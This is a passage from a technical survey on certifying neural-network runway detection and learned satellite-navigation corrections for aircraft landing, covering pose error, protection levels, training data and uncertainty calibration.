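Valentin and colleagues computed the pose and this covariance in 0.4 milliseconds on a laptop. The formula treats the projection as linear near the solution and requires a correct model of the pixel errors. In real sensor data, the errors of different corners were sometimes correlated. When the team simulated correlated errors but set the solver to treat them as independent, the computed pose uncertainty was too small.

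Small pixel errors can become large position errors. A camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels shows a 45 m wide runway as 30 pixels wide from 3 km away (2,000 × 45/3,000 = 30). If the network places each near corner one pixel too far inward, the width shrinks to 28 pixels and the computed distance becomes 3,214 m, an error of 214 m. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the same two pixels would produce an error of more than 900 m at 6 km. The far corners provide some more information about distance, but Valentin and colleagues also warn that errors above two pixels can cause position errors of hundreds of metres at typical approach distances, especially along the track.

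This affects a landing system that steers by angles much less than one that relies on distance or height. If the attitude is correct, the aircraft's computed position shifts along its line of sight to the runway, so its computed height grows in the same proportion as its computed distance and the computed slope stays at three degrees.

### What a wrong corner does to the pose

The network's four corners give eight coordinates, and the pose has six unknowns, so the fit has two redundant measurements. A monitor can test the misfit between the network's corners and those projected from the fitted pose, but this misfit reflects only the part of the corner error that no change in pose could produce. The rest of the error shifts the estimated pose and leaves no misfit.

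In one example from Valentin and colleagues, a network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No pose could match both the far and near corners, so the poor fit exposed the fault. But if all four corners shift sideways by the same few pixels, the solver can match them almost perfectly by slightly changing the heading, so it returns a wrong heading with a good fit.

Supplying the attitude from the inertial unit removes three unknowns and leaves five spare coordinates. The same sideways shift is then easier to detect, because if the aircraft really moved sideways, the near corners would shift further than the far ones. Supplying the attitude also helps with estimating distance, because when the corners are seen almost head-on, moving along the track and tilting the nose shift them in nearly the same way, and the two are hard to tell apart if the solver has to estimate both.

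Bruvik and colleagues measured the benefit of supplying the attitude in a simulation of a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with noise of one pixel. At a distance of 2 km and with the full pose unknown, the along-track protection level was over 700 m, and the sideways and vertical levels were between 24 and 52 m. With the attitude supplied, the along-track level fell below 140 m, the sideways level to about 2.5 m, and the vertical level to about 6 m.

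These figures leave out any error in the supplied attitude. At 2 km, a heading error of a tenth of a degree causes a sideways error of about 3.5 m, which is more than the 2.5 m bound. A slightly misaligned camera mount has the same effect, so the engineer has to include both errors in the bound.

More keypoints also help. In the same simulation at 1 km, again with unknown attitude, going from four keypoints to 20 along the runway edges reduced the along-track level from over 400 m to about 32 m. The simulated noise was independent at each point. On a real runway, a strip of snow along an edge could displace many points together, and the extra points would then help far less.

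### From the pose to the autopilot

Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues (2024), in *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner*, show how to connect a camera to an already certified autopilot. Their Kalman filter combines camera and inertial measurements into a position, which the software converts into the two angular deviations that an instrument landing system would supply. The autopilot's guidance rules can therefore stay the same. The alternative, steering directly from the image without computing a position, needs new guidance rules, which the team expects to be hard to certify.

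The design finds the runway's centre line with conventional image processing, so its results don't show how neural networks would perform, but the interface would suit a network equally well. In simulated landings of a Boeing 747 at Toulouse, the lateral error averaged zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1 m, and the vertical error averaged 0.8 m with a standard deviation of 0.7 m. In darker images, lateral errors approached 2 m when the aircraft was far from the runway.

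The design also contains a feedback loop that a network-based system could easily reproduce. The software tracks the part of the image that contains the runway. If this differs too much from where the filter's position estimate places the runway, the software resets the search area to match the filter. A wrong estimate can then direct the search to the wrong part of the image, where the software may find a line that appears to confirm the estimate. Engineers must remove this loop if they want the camera to be an independent check.

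### Corrections to satellite measurements

A satellite receiver times each signal and converts the travel time into a range. Each range includes the receiver's clock error, so the receiver solves for four unknowns, three of position and one of time. With ten satellites in view, it has six more ranges than it needs. In cities, a signal that bounces off a building travels further, which makes its range too long. The size of this error depends on the buildings, the satellite's direction and the antenna, so it is hard to model, and learning it from data is attractive.

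In one design, the network corrects an existing position estimate. *Improving GNSS Positioning using Neural Network-based Corrections* (Kanhere, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) starts from a rough position and computes the gap between each measured range and the range this position implies. The network takes these gaps and the satellite directions, for any number of satellites in any order, and outputs a shift in position. To stop it from memorising the training data, Kanhere and colleagues also moved the starting positions at random and recomputed the gaps, which created new training examples from the same measurements. On real data from Android phones, the method beat weighted least squares, the standard calculation that gives less weight to noisier ranges. *PC-DeepNet* (2025) also adds a learned shift, but its starting position comes from a version of weighted least squares that is less sensitive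 to outliers.

With this interface, the usual consistency check cannot be used to distinguish good corrections from bad ones. A least-squares position is by definition the one that fits the ranges best, so any correction that shifts it, good or bad, makes the fit worse.

*NeRC* (Weng, Ling and colleagues, 2025) corrects each range before the position calculation. The researchers object to networks that output position corrections because such networks are black boxes and their accuracy depends heavily on the starting position. Instead, a small network estimates the error of each range from signal strength, satellite elevation and several other inputs. A conventional estimator then subtracts these errors and fits a window of recent measurements together. The researchers report better accuracy than earlier methods in tests on public smartphone data and their own recordings.

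Nobody can accurately measure the error in each range, because the receiver's clock error is unknown. The network is therefore trained on known positions. The training program computes how the position error changes with each range correction and adjusts the network's weights to reduce that error.

This design keeps the spare satellites, and an engineer can still calculate how far a wrong correction of 10 m on one satellite would move the position. But two features weaken the redundancy. One network produces all the corrections, and its inputs for every satellite include the same rough position and the same overall misfit, so one bad input can disturb all the corrections together, whereas RAIM works best when only one or two satellites are wrong. Training the network on positions also leaves part of the corrections unchecked. If every correction is 5 m too large, the calculation puts the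 difference into the clock error and the position stays the same, so the engineer cannot treat the individual corrections as validated range errors.

In a more cautious design, the network only decides which signals to use. Kanhere and colleagues describe earlier examples, including a classifier by Hsu (2017) that separated direct from reflected signals better than a fixed threshold did, and a network by Zhang and colleagues (2021) that predicted satellite visibility and range uncertainty. Such a network cannot add a false correction to a range, but it can still reject good satellites, which weakens the geometry. If it leaves mostly reflected signals that happen to agree, the position will be wrong even though the ranges are consistent.

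These satellite methods are designed for phones and vehicles among buildings, so they are more relevant to cars and trains than to airliners on approach. A network that has learned how reflections behave also offers no evident protection against spoofing, in which the transmitter can make all the false ranges consistent with one another.

### Noise settings and filter gains

A network can also set the filter's noise values rather than contribute to its measurements. Engineers often use one fixed R for a whole operation because they have no good way to update it as conditions change. Valentin and colleagues replaced it with the pose covariance that their solver computed for each image, so the filter gave less weight to a hazy image than to a clear one. On the one approach they filtered, filtering this way halved the stated uncertainty in each direction, and the errors in each direction still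 matched it.

The match failed for the three directions taken together. This matters because the deviation from a sloping approach path combines height and distance, so its uncertainty depends on how the errors in the two are related. A single approach also provides far too little data to judge rare errors.

The same idea works with inertial sensors. A network could read the last second of a car's accelerations and rotations, detect that the car is probably skidding, and raise the noise value attached to the filter's assumption that cars do not slide sideways. Engineers can still review every equation of the filter. They can also set a minimum value for R. In the height example, a minimum of 12 m² would keep the gain at or below 0.25 for that prediction, whatever the network output. If the network sets R too high, the filter ignores good measurements, but P then grows and the system can raise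 an alert. The minimum does not help against a constant bias, as the ten shadowed images showed.

KalmanNet-type filters go further: a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next, outputs the gain K itself. This is attractive when nobody knows Q and R well. But the standard filter computes P from Q and R, and without them it has no basis for a protection level. If the engineer does have good values for both, a longer formula gives the variance for any gain. In the height example, a gain of 0.8 with a true noise variance of 12 m² gives

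(1 − 0.8)² × 4 + 0.8² × 12 = 7.84 m²,

almost twice the variance of ignoring the camera altogether. The formula assumes that the gain does not depend on the measurement's error. A network that computes the gain from the same measurement breaks that assumption. Learned noise settings therefore suit a high-integrity system better than a learned gain, even though both affect the position only through the filter's weighting.

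### Accuracy without integrity

The satellite studies aim to reduce position error, but a smaller average error does not limit the size of the rare large ones. Kanhere et al. and Weng et al. list new network designs, training methods and accuracy gains among their contributions, but no protection level or integrity risk.

Of the designs compared here, the keypoint design comes closest to reporting integrity, because Bruvik and colleagues compute protection levels for it. With the attitude supplied, the simulated lateral and vertical levels at 2 km are below the Category I alert limits of 40 m and 10 m, but the along-track level is as high as 140 m. As discussed earlier, these levels also assume a lenient integrity risk of 10⁻⁵ and an unmeasured fault rate.

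For the runway approach, the engineer should have the network output keypoints for a conventional solver, use more than four points, and take the attitude from the inertial unit with a stated error. The corners can go directly into the Kalman filter, without a separate pose calculation for each image. The filter can then use an image that shows only two corners, but each image still needs its own consistency check, because two corners alone are not enough to detect an error in one of them.

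## Setting operating conditions, requirements and training data

Engineers cannot write the corner-finding network line by line from requirements, so they instead specify the conditions in which it must work, the pixel errors the rest of the system can tolerate, and the images used to train and evaluate it. EASA's W-shaped development process for learned components starts from the same specifications.

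Daedalean, a Swiss company, went through these steps with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2020 and 2021. Its prototype uses a single camera to guide light aircraft towards a runway. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the work from the first requirements to flight tests in Florida.

### Writing the operational design domain

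The operational design domain is a list of conditions with a limit for each. Daedalean's main limits were these:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Runway | Hard surface, in use, listed in the database |
| Markings | Clearly visible, with no snow over them |
| Distance to the runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles (about 560 m to 3.7 km) |
| Angle of approach | 2.5 to 8 degrees |
| Sideways angle from the centre line | Under 5 degrees |
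| Aircraft attitude | Heading within 30 degrees of the runway, pitch under 20, roll under 30 |
| Light | Daytime, sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon |
| Visibility | At least 4 km |

Pilots need these limits to know when to ignore the system, and the data team needs them to decide which images to collect. But software cannot check directly from an image whether visibility is at least 4 km, so the team added limits on image properties that software can compute: brightness between 30 and 140, contrast between 25 and 95, and sharpness above 4.5.

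EASA calls the operating conditions for the whole system the "operational domain" and the more detailed conditions for the learned component the "operational design domain" (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*). The applicant has to trace one to the other, which can expose conflicts. For example, a sun 6 degrees above the horizon is within Daedalean's limits for the system, but its glare could push the image brightness above the learned component's limit of 140. The engineer must then either collect images with glare and raise the brightness limit, or forbid approaches into a low sun.

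Camera faults belong on the list too. For each fault, the engineer decides whether the network has to cope with it, in which case the training data needs examples, or whether something else has to detect it. A water drop on the lens makes the image less sharp, but a camera mount that has slipped by half a degree does not, so no measure of image quality will reveal the slip.

### Turning metres into pixels

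The next step is to derive the permitted pixel error from the permitted position error. An aircraft at a height of 60 m on a three-degree slope is about 1,145 m from the near end of the runway. If the runway is 45 m wide and the camera has the 2,000-pixel focal length from the earlier example, that end is 79 pixels wide in the image. If the attitude is correct, the computed height is inversely proportional to this width. Measuring the width 11 pixels too narrow therefore raises the computed height from 60 m to 70 m, an error equal to a 10 m alert limit. At 3 km the runway is only 30 pixels wide, and an error of 1.8 pixels produces the same 10 m height error.

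An accuracy of 4 m requires the width error to stay within about 5 pixels at the decision height and 0.7 pixels at 3 km in 95 per cent of cases. The actual limits are tighter because errors in the database, the camera mount and the supplied attitude also reduce accuracy.

The requirement therefore has to specify a distance and a percentile. An average is not enough. The network that Valentin and colleagues trained in 2026 had a median error of 1.9 pixels on test images but a mean of 4.4, because a minority of obscured or partly cropped runways produced far larger errors. The requirement also has to specify whether the distance is measured in pixels of the camera image or of the resized crop. Daedalean's software resized each crop to 128 by 128 pixels, so when the runway is large in the image, one crop pixel can cover seven or more camera pixels.

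Daedalean chose not to rely on runway corners alone, because trees can hide them and small errors in locating them can cause large errors in height. Its network outputs six numbers that describe the runway's outline, including the vanishing point where the two sides would meet and the angle between the sides. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how far a small error in each number would move the computed position, for aircraft positions throughout the domain. Within 1 km of the runway and in line with it, small errors in any of the six numbers had little effect on the computed distance and height. Far from the runway, the computed height depended strongly on the angle between the sides, which was also one of the numbers the network estimated poorly on runways it had not seen in training.

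### Measuring coverage

The engineer can check whether the images cover the domain by dividing each condition into intervals and counting the combinations that contain data. Balduzzi and colleagues split three position parameters into ten intervals each, giving 1,000 boxes, of which about 700 contained at least one image. Most of the empty boxes were positions that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach from far to one side. The data also included no desert surroundings, no runways wider than 50 m and too little bad weather, and the team concluded that it was incomplete.

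The 70 per cent figure is generous, because a box counts as filled if it holds a single image, and the boxes ignore light, weather and attitude. Dividing each of the six pose numbers (position and attitude) into ten intervals would give a million boxes, and Daedalean's set of about 230,000 images could fill at most 23 per cent of them.

A more realistic plan sets a minimum for each condition and each pair of conditions. Six parameters form 15 pairs, which makes 1,500 boxes. Testing pairs can still miss a problem that appears only when three conditions occur together, such as low sun on a wet runway beside a parallel taxiway, so the engineer adds the combinations that the hazard analysis identifies.

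The minimum amount of data should be a number of approaches, not images. Daedalean's camera took six images a second, and Balduzzi and colleagues found that the network's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds. A 90-second approach therefore produces 540 images but only about 30 independent errors. By the same calculation, the roughly 20,000 images that the team collected on 40 approaches in Florida yield about 1,200 independent errors. Those errors come from only a few runways and the weather on three flights.

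The same problem affects the statistical guarantee that Balduzzi and colleagues calculated for the network's average error. For illustration, they assumed a million independent test images, or 46 hours of flight with a runway in view. Correlation would reduce that to about 55,000 independent errors and make the margin on the average about four times as wide. They also excluded one runway because the network's errors there were clearly biased. The calculation demonstrates the method, but an assessor cannot accept its result as a guarantee for arbitrary runways.

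### Keeping airports apart

Engineers divide their images into three sets. They use training images to adjust the weights, validation images to choose between candidate networks, and test images to evaluate the final network once. If they shuffle all the images and split them at random, a validation image may have been taken within a sixth of a second of a training image, so the network can score well by memorizing the runway.

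Daedalean's results show how much this matters. Daedalean had over 200,000 hand-labelled real images from 14 airports and made several validation sets. The table gives errors from partway through training for one of the six outputs, the distance in the image from the vanishing point to the start of the runway.

| Validation images | Median error | 95th percentile | Errors within one stated standard deviation |
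|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from the training flights | 1.6 pixels | 18.3 pixels | 76% |
| New approaches at a Florida runway | 1.8 pixels | 12.9 pixels | 63% |
| New approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 pixels | 31.9 pixels | 80% |
| New approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 pixels | 51.6 pixels | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 pixels | 312.5 pixels | 27% |

The median error on new runways was more than ten times the error on the random images. The last column should be about 68 per cent if the network's uncertainty estimates are correct, so its estimates for new runways were also far too low. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some features of its training runways.

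All images of an airport, including simulated ones, should therefore go in the same subset of the data. Daedalean built no test set, because of the cost and because the system was still being designed. The team used the validation images instead, but it had already used them to choose the network, which tends to inflate the scores.

Labels need a separate check because the network is scored against them, so the scores cannot reveal an error common to all the labels. Suppose the annotators mark a painted line 1 m inside each edge of a 45 m runway, while the database gives the full width. The network learns to mark the same lines, which are 43 m apart, and at a true height of 60 m the computed height is 2.8 m too large, even though the scores are excellent. Comparing the labels with satellite navigation positions recorded in flight can reveal this error.

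At Daedalean, trained annotators spent about 20 seconds on each image, or about 1,100 hours in total. The developers then inspected a random sample from each batch and could accept or reject the batch but not correct it, which kept the two teams' responsibilities separate. Some errors still got through, and one of the worst cases the team examined turned out to be a wrong label rather than a mistake by the network.

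### LARD and simulated images

Few engineers can afford 200,000 labelled flight images, but simulated images are much cheaper. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) presents an open dataset of runway images, most of them generated from Google Earth, with a smaller set taken from real landing videos and labelled by hand. The generator is also public. It labels each image automatically by using the virtual camera's position and the runway's coordinates to calculate where each corner of the runway appears.

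*LARD 2.0* (2026) extends the dataset to hundreds of large airports with several runways. It also narrows the cone of approach positions and divides it into segments. It labels each image as inside the operational design domain or in an extended version of it, so engineers can report results for the two separately. The LARDv2 images that Valentin and colleagues used come from the X-Plane flight simulator, Google Earth Studio, and the satellite map services ArcGIS and Bing Maps. The test set has 47,472 images.

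None of these four sources provides images from a camera on an aircraft. Map services prefer cloudless pictures, and a simulator adds haze by formula, usually without the spray, reflections and dirty glass of a real approach in rain. Handling simulated haze therefore doesn't show that a network can handle real haze, and evidence about weather has to come from real flights. Simulation is better suited to varying geometry, for example to cover positions that were too dangerous for Daedalean to fly.

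A network can also learn features specific to the simulator's images. Valentin and colleagues ranked the network's internal features by how evenly they occurred across the four sources. The less even half received about 18 per cent of the weight in the output stage, so the network relied partly on features tied to particular sources. The other half may not transfer to real images either, because a feature common to all four sources may be missing from them.

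Altering real images carries a similar risk. Daedalean randomly rotated its training images to simulate roll, but real aircraft usually approach with their wings level. The network showed a slight bias on real validation images, and the team attributed it to this difference.

### Two runways in one image

Many LARDv2 images show two or three parallel runways, but the label gives the corners of only one. About 64 per cent of the dataset comes from airports with parallel runways, although not every image from those airports shows more than one.

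Suppose the left runway's corner is in column 60 and the right runway's in column 160, and each is the labelled one half the time. The average squared loss for an answer û is

½(û − 60)² + ½(û − 160)²,

which is smallest at û = 110. The best possible network under this loss puts the corner midway between the runways and is 50 pixels wrong every time. More images or a larger network would not help, because the labels would still disagree. The specification asks for "the runway" without saying which one.

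A network might learn to pick whichever runway the aircraft is lined up with. It would then fail when the aircraft has lined up with the wrong runway, which is the case that matters most.

Valentin and colleagues fixed the specification by adding an input for the choice of runway. They painted a small block in the top-left corner of each image, red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre. They suggest that a system for real flights could supply this choice separately from the image. An engineer can test the input by giving the network the same image with each colour in turn and checking that its answer refers to a different runway each time. The input does not protect against a pilot selecting the wrong runway.

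### Freezing the model and checking the whole chain

Once the team has chosen a network, it freezes the weights and records a checksum. Engineers then transfer the network to the aircraft's computer, often after removing some weights or storing them with fewer digits. Either change can alter the outputs, so the team runs all its datasets again on the aircraft's computer and compares the results. The team should deduct the permitted difference from the pixel allowance.

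The network's speed matters as much as matching outputs. Daedalean's test computer could run the runway-finding network only once every 1.4 seconds. An aircraft turning at 3 degrees per second rotates by more than 4 degrees in that time, which moves the runway by about 150 pixels in the example camera's image.

Balduzzi and colleagues next tested the pose filter by simulating a straight and a curved approach, adding random errors to the network's six outputs, and running each approach 20 times. Without a filter, the computed position was noisy, especially on the curved approach. An extended Kalman filter, a version for non-linear measurements, removed most of the noise and left no large outliers. But the simulation drew a new error for every image, although the team had measured error correlations lasting about three seconds, and it used error statistics that left out the biased runway. Both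 choices make the filter look better than it would be in flight.

### What the flight tests found

On 31 March 2021 a Cessna 182 flew eighteen test approaches in Florida with FAA staff on board. The first was to a runway from the training data. Guidance began 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the way. That angle is about 24 m of height at the start and 8 m where the planned guidance ends. The team assumed an uncertainty of 10 m in the GPS track, so the comparison could not have confirmed a 10 m alert limit.

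Sharp turns made the system lose the runway for a few seconds, which the team blamed on the slow computer. At Vero Beach, an airport absent from the training data, the system worked on two of four approaches to one runway. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system never locked on to the intended one, but it reported high uncertainty and gave no guidance. It worked on all three approaches to the longer parallel runway, even with the sun in view, but slightly underestimated distance and height because the database had the wrong runway width.

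As the evening grew darker, the system found the runway later and later, and on the final landing it failed to find the runway, although the FAA pilots could still see it. The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than the pilots' view. The low light was outside the stated limits, and the failure shows why those limits have to describe what the camera can capture.

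Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which resembled a runway with its two ends. The requirements listed taxiways, access roads and closed runways as things it must not mistake for a runway, but did not list rivers. The team had also switched off its unfinished detector for unfamiliar inputs.

Engineers cannot tell from a list of conditions alone what is missing, so they have to look for omissions in recorded flights and in the network's behaviour. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred small parts of the image and found that the network's outputs depended on the runway, as intended, but also on the horizon. The domain's limits do not require a visible horizon, and there may not be one in a mountain valley. Engineers who find such an omission have to add the condition, collect images for it and retrain the network. They then have to repeat all the earlier checks,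 because retraining can change the network's behaviour in conditions where it had already passed.

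## Turning the network's output into a bound on position error

To compute a protection level, the system needs each runway corner's estimated position and the uncertainty in that estimate. It needs a new uncertainty estimate for every image, because the same network can be accurate to half a pixel on a clear day and wrong by several pixels in haze. Engineers can train the network to output this uncertainty. They can easily check it at ordinary probabilities, but can barely check it at the tiny probabilities that integrity requires.

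### Training a network to output its uncertainty

Nobody can label an image with the correct uncertainty, so training has to derive it from the network's errors. For each image coordinate the network outputs a position μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve, or Gaussian. Training adjusts the weights so that the labelled coordinates y become as probable as possible under these curves. This is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of the probability. Without a constant that plays no role, the loss for one coordinate is

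L = (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + log σ.

The first term grows as the error becomes large compared with σ, and the second grows with σ. For an error of 3 pixels, the loss is 4.5 if σ is 1, 1.6 if σ is 3, and 2.3 if σ is 10, with its minimum at σ = 3. No network can predict the error in a single image, but over many similar images the loss is smallest when σ equals the root mean square of their errors.

Valentin and colleagues trained their 2025 runway networks with this kind of loss. The formula in their paper counts the logarithm twice, which may be a misprint. If they trained on the formula as printed, the σ that minimises the loss would be about 30 per cent smaller than the real spread of the errors, so an assessor should check the loss in the training code.

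Training μ and σ together can lower the loss on difficult images by raising σ, without improving the corner positions. The slope of the loss with respect to μ is proportional to the error divided by σ², so for the same error, the slope for an image with a σ of 3 is a ninth of the slope for an image with a σ of 1. *Data-driven protection levels for camera and 3D map-based safe urban localization* (Gupta and Gao, 2021) reduces this problem by training two networks in turns, one for the position error and one for its uncertainty.

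*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) completely separates predicting keypoints from estimating their uncertainty. The Airbus-led team freezes a finished keypoint network and adds small output stages that learn only the uncertainty. The keypoint positions don't change, so engineers need not repeat their accuracy tests. The added stages output a two-by-two covariance for each keypoint, which can describe errors that are larger in one direction, such as along a blurred runway edge. The team gives small objects extra weight during training because their uncertainties were otherwise less reliable. This matters for landing, since a distant runway is small in the image.

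A network's errors are usually smaller on its training images than on new ones, so the learned σ tends to be too small. Klushyn and colleagues correct this by multiplying each keypoint's σ by its own factor, which they fit on images kept out of training.

### Calibration and sharpness

A network is well calibrated if errors of each size occur as often as its stated uncertainties imply. For a Gaussian, about 68 per cent of errors should lie within one stated standard deviation and 95 per cent within two. Engineers plot the observed share against the expected share at many such levels, and a perfectly calibrated network produces a diagonal line.

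A network's stated uncertainty can be about right on average but too small in some conditions. Suppose a network outputs a σ of 2 pixels for every image, but the real standard deviation is 1 pixel in clear images and 2.65 pixels in hazy ones, with equal numbers of each. About 93 per cent of all errors are within two stated standard deviations, close to the 95 per cent expected for normally distributed errors, but in haze the share is only 87 per cent. Engineers therefore need to measure calibration separately for each condition in the operational design domain. Klushyn and colleagues also sort keypoints by stated uncertainty and compare stated and actual errors within each group.

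Sharpness describes how small the stated uncertainties are. A network that outputs 1 pixel in clear air and 2.65 in haze is better calibrated than the one that always outputs 2, and it is sharper on clear days. A network that isn't sharp can still be safe, but its protection levels are larger than necessary, so the system is available less often.

In the 2025 experiments, Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images from LARD. Their three soft-argmax networks had mean errors of 0.50 to 0.80 pixels. The team examined calibration for the least accurate one, whose predicted standard deviation was typically about 1 pixel. Its calibration line was close to the diagonal, but its errors were slightly larger than the predicted standard deviations implied. For safety-critical use, the team suggests increasing every standard deviation by about 20 per cent.

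That 20 per cent is only a starting point. The paper describes a random split of the images, so the same runway could appear in both training and validation. The team also derived the factor from the same validation images that showed the problem. In Daedalean's data, only 27 per cent of errors on unseen runways were within one stated standard deviation. If those errors were normally distributed, the real standard deviation was about 2.9 times the stated one, far more than a 20 per cent widening would cover. Daedalean used a different network, but its result is a good reason to derive the factor from airports the network has never seen.

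### From pixels to a protection level

Once each corner has an uncertainty, the pose solver's covariance formula turns pixels into metres and gives a standard deviation σ_pos for each direction. Multiplying this by a suitable factor bounds the effect of ordinary noise. But one corner may also be badly wrong without anyone noticing, and the protection level has to cover that too. Bruvik and colleagues add the two effects:

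protection level = k σ_pos + g λ.

The factor k follows from the share of the integrity risk given to noise. In the simulated case, that share is half of 10⁻⁵, which gives k = 4.56. The term gλ covers an undetected fault.

A simpler system illustrates the second term. It averages two independent height measurements, each with a standard deviation of 2 m. The average has a standard deviation of 1.41 m, so the noise term is about 6.5 m. The system raises an alert if the two measurements differ by more than 12.5 m. Noise alone causes a difference that large once in 100,000 cases.

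Now let each measurement be faulty with probability 10⁻⁴. The other half of the integrity risk then allows the check to miss

5×10⁻⁶ ÷ 2×10⁻⁴ = 0.025,

or 2.5 per cent of faults. A fault of 18 m is just large enough for this, because noise brings the difference below 12.5 m in 2.5 per cent of cases. It shifts the average by 9 m. The protection level is therefore 6.5 + 9 = 15.5 m, and more than half of it covers a fault that is probably not there.

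In the formula, λ is the size of this barely detectable fault, measured by the misfit it leaves in units of noise. The slope g is the position error in metres per unit of misfit. Here λ is 6.4 and g is 1.41 m.

A faulty runway corner can be displaced in any direction in the image. For each of the six pose numbers, the algorithm finds the direction that moves that number furthest for a given misfit, repeats this for every corner, and uses the largest g. With four corners, λ is about 7.

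Both terms are proportional to the pixel noise, so if the network outputs 1 pixel when the true noise is 1.2, the protection level should be 20 per cent larger than the one the system computes. Quadrupling the number of keypoints spread along the runway reduces the noise term to about a half, and the fault term to about a third because a single wrong point then has less influence on the pose.

The result depends on which faults the engineer allows for. If every corner could be wrong in any way at once, no finite bound would exist, because some combinations of errors produce exactly the corner positions of a different pose. Covering two faulty corners at once takes at least five keypoints when the attitude is unknown. The calculation treats the camera projection as linear near the estimated pose. Bruvik and colleagues say that engineers must limit the real fault rate per keypoint and validate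 the network's uncertainties before anyone uses the bounds in operation.

### Why good calibration says little about rare errors

For a bell curve, the bound that errors exceed only once in ten million cases is 5.33 standard deviations from zero. Suppose the real errors are also bell-shaped, but 20 per cent wider than stated. The same bound is then only 5.33/1.2 = 4.44 real standard deviations from zero, and errors exceed it at a rate of about 9×10⁻⁶, some 90 times too often. The same mistake has a much smaller effect at ordinary probabilities:

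| Intended exceedance rate | Bound, in stated standard deviations | Actual rate if errors are 20% wider | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 10⁻³ | 3.29 | 6×10⁻³ | 6 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.42 | 2.3×10⁻⁴ | 23 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5.33 | 9×10⁻⁶ | 90 |

Assuming the wrong shape for the error distribution makes the bound less reliable than assuming the wrong width. The Student-t distribution looks like a bell curve in the middle but has heavier tails, whose weight depends on a number called the degrees of freedom. If the errors follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and exactly the standard deviation the network states, about 94.7 per cent of them are within the 95 per cent bound calculated from a normal distribution, so an engineer would call the network well calibrated. Yet one error in 1,000 is beyond 5.33 standard deviations, where a normal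 distribution would put only one in ten million. That is 10,000 times too many, and a correct bound for one in ten million would be at 35 standard deviations.

Real keypoint errors can have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Klushyn and colleagues tested two families of networks that locate people's joints in everyday photographs. For one of the larger networks, the share of errors within a given bound differed from the predicted share by an average of 6 percentage points when the errors were modelled as Gaussian, and by 0.2 points when they were modelled with a Student-t distribution. Rescaling the Gaussian brought its variances closer to the real ones but made the predicted shares less accurate, because no single width could match both the middle and the tails of the error distribution.

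The team traces the heavy tails partly to the loss that such networks commonly use for keypoint positions. The slope of this loss vanishes for very large errors, so a joint placed on the wrong leg has almost no effect on training. A runway network trained on the Gaussian loss does not have this weakness, and Valentin and colleagues found that a Gaussian matched their validation errors well. They also argue that many small independent causes, such as camera noise and changes in lighting, should add up to a Gaussian, but this argument applies only to the middle of the distribution. A network that mistakes a taxiway corner for a runway corner makes one large error with a single cause, and the size of its everyday errors does not indicate how often this happens.

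The data set is also too small to show whether the network's errors exceed their bound with a probability of only 10⁻⁷. It has 1,261 images with eight coordinates in each, which gives 10,088 errors. Even if all of these were independent, a network that exceeded its bound with a probability of 9×10⁻⁶ would have less than one chance in ten of producing a single such error in the whole set.

If no exceedance occurs in N independent cases, an engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/N. Demonstrating a rate below 10⁻⁷ therefore takes about 30 million independent cases. Daedalean's recordings yielded about 30 per approach, so about a million approaches would be needed. The Category I limit of 2×10⁻⁷ is stricter because it applies to a whole approach. With 30 independent cases per approach, each can have an exceedance probability of only about 7×10⁻⁹. This raises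 the multiplier only from 5.33 to 5.8, but it raises the number of approaches needed to 15 million.

### Ensembles, conformal prediction and overbounding

Engineers have other ways to derive or correct an uncertainty, and each relies on a different assumption.

| Method | Assumption | Guarantee if the assumption holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Networks disagree where they are wrong | None |
| Conformal prediction | New cases and calibration cases are exchangeable | Average miss rate no higher than chosen, but no finite bound below 1 in n + 1 |
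| Overbounding | The chosen tail is at least as heavy as the real one, including beyond the data | The bound holds at every probability that the overbound covers |

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights. If five networks put a corner in columns 112, 113, 115, 116 and 119, each with a stated standard deviation of 1 pixel, the combined answer is the mean, column 115. Its variance is the average stated variance plus the variance between the answers, 1 + 6 = 7, so the standard deviation rises to 2.6 pixels. This helps with images for which the training data did not determine the answer. But if all five networks wrongly choose the same taxiway corner, both the spread and the stated uncertainty are small. In experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, networks trained on the same data often failed on the same images. An ensemble can therefore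 flag a doubtful image, but it gives no basis for a stated integrity risk.

Conformal prediction does come with a guarantee, and it doesn't assume a bell curve. The engineer takes n calibration images with known corners and computes a score for each, for example the largest corner error divided by its stated standard deviation. To limit the miss rate to α, the engineer sorts the scores and picks the one at position

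(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 1,261 images and a miss rate of 1 per cent, the bound uses the 1,250th smallest score. If that score is 3.4, the bound for each corner in a new image is 3.4 times the standard deviation the network gives for that corner.

The proof ranks the new image's score among the 1,261 calibration scores. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,262 places. It therefore has a 1 in 1,262 chance of being the largest. For any smaller miss rate, the formula requires the 1,262nd of 1,261 scores, which does not exist, so the only valid bound is infinite. A miss rate of 10⁻⁷ requires almost ten million calibration cases. Even then, the bound would be the largest score among them, so one image in which the network placed a corner on a taxiway could make it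 too wide to use.

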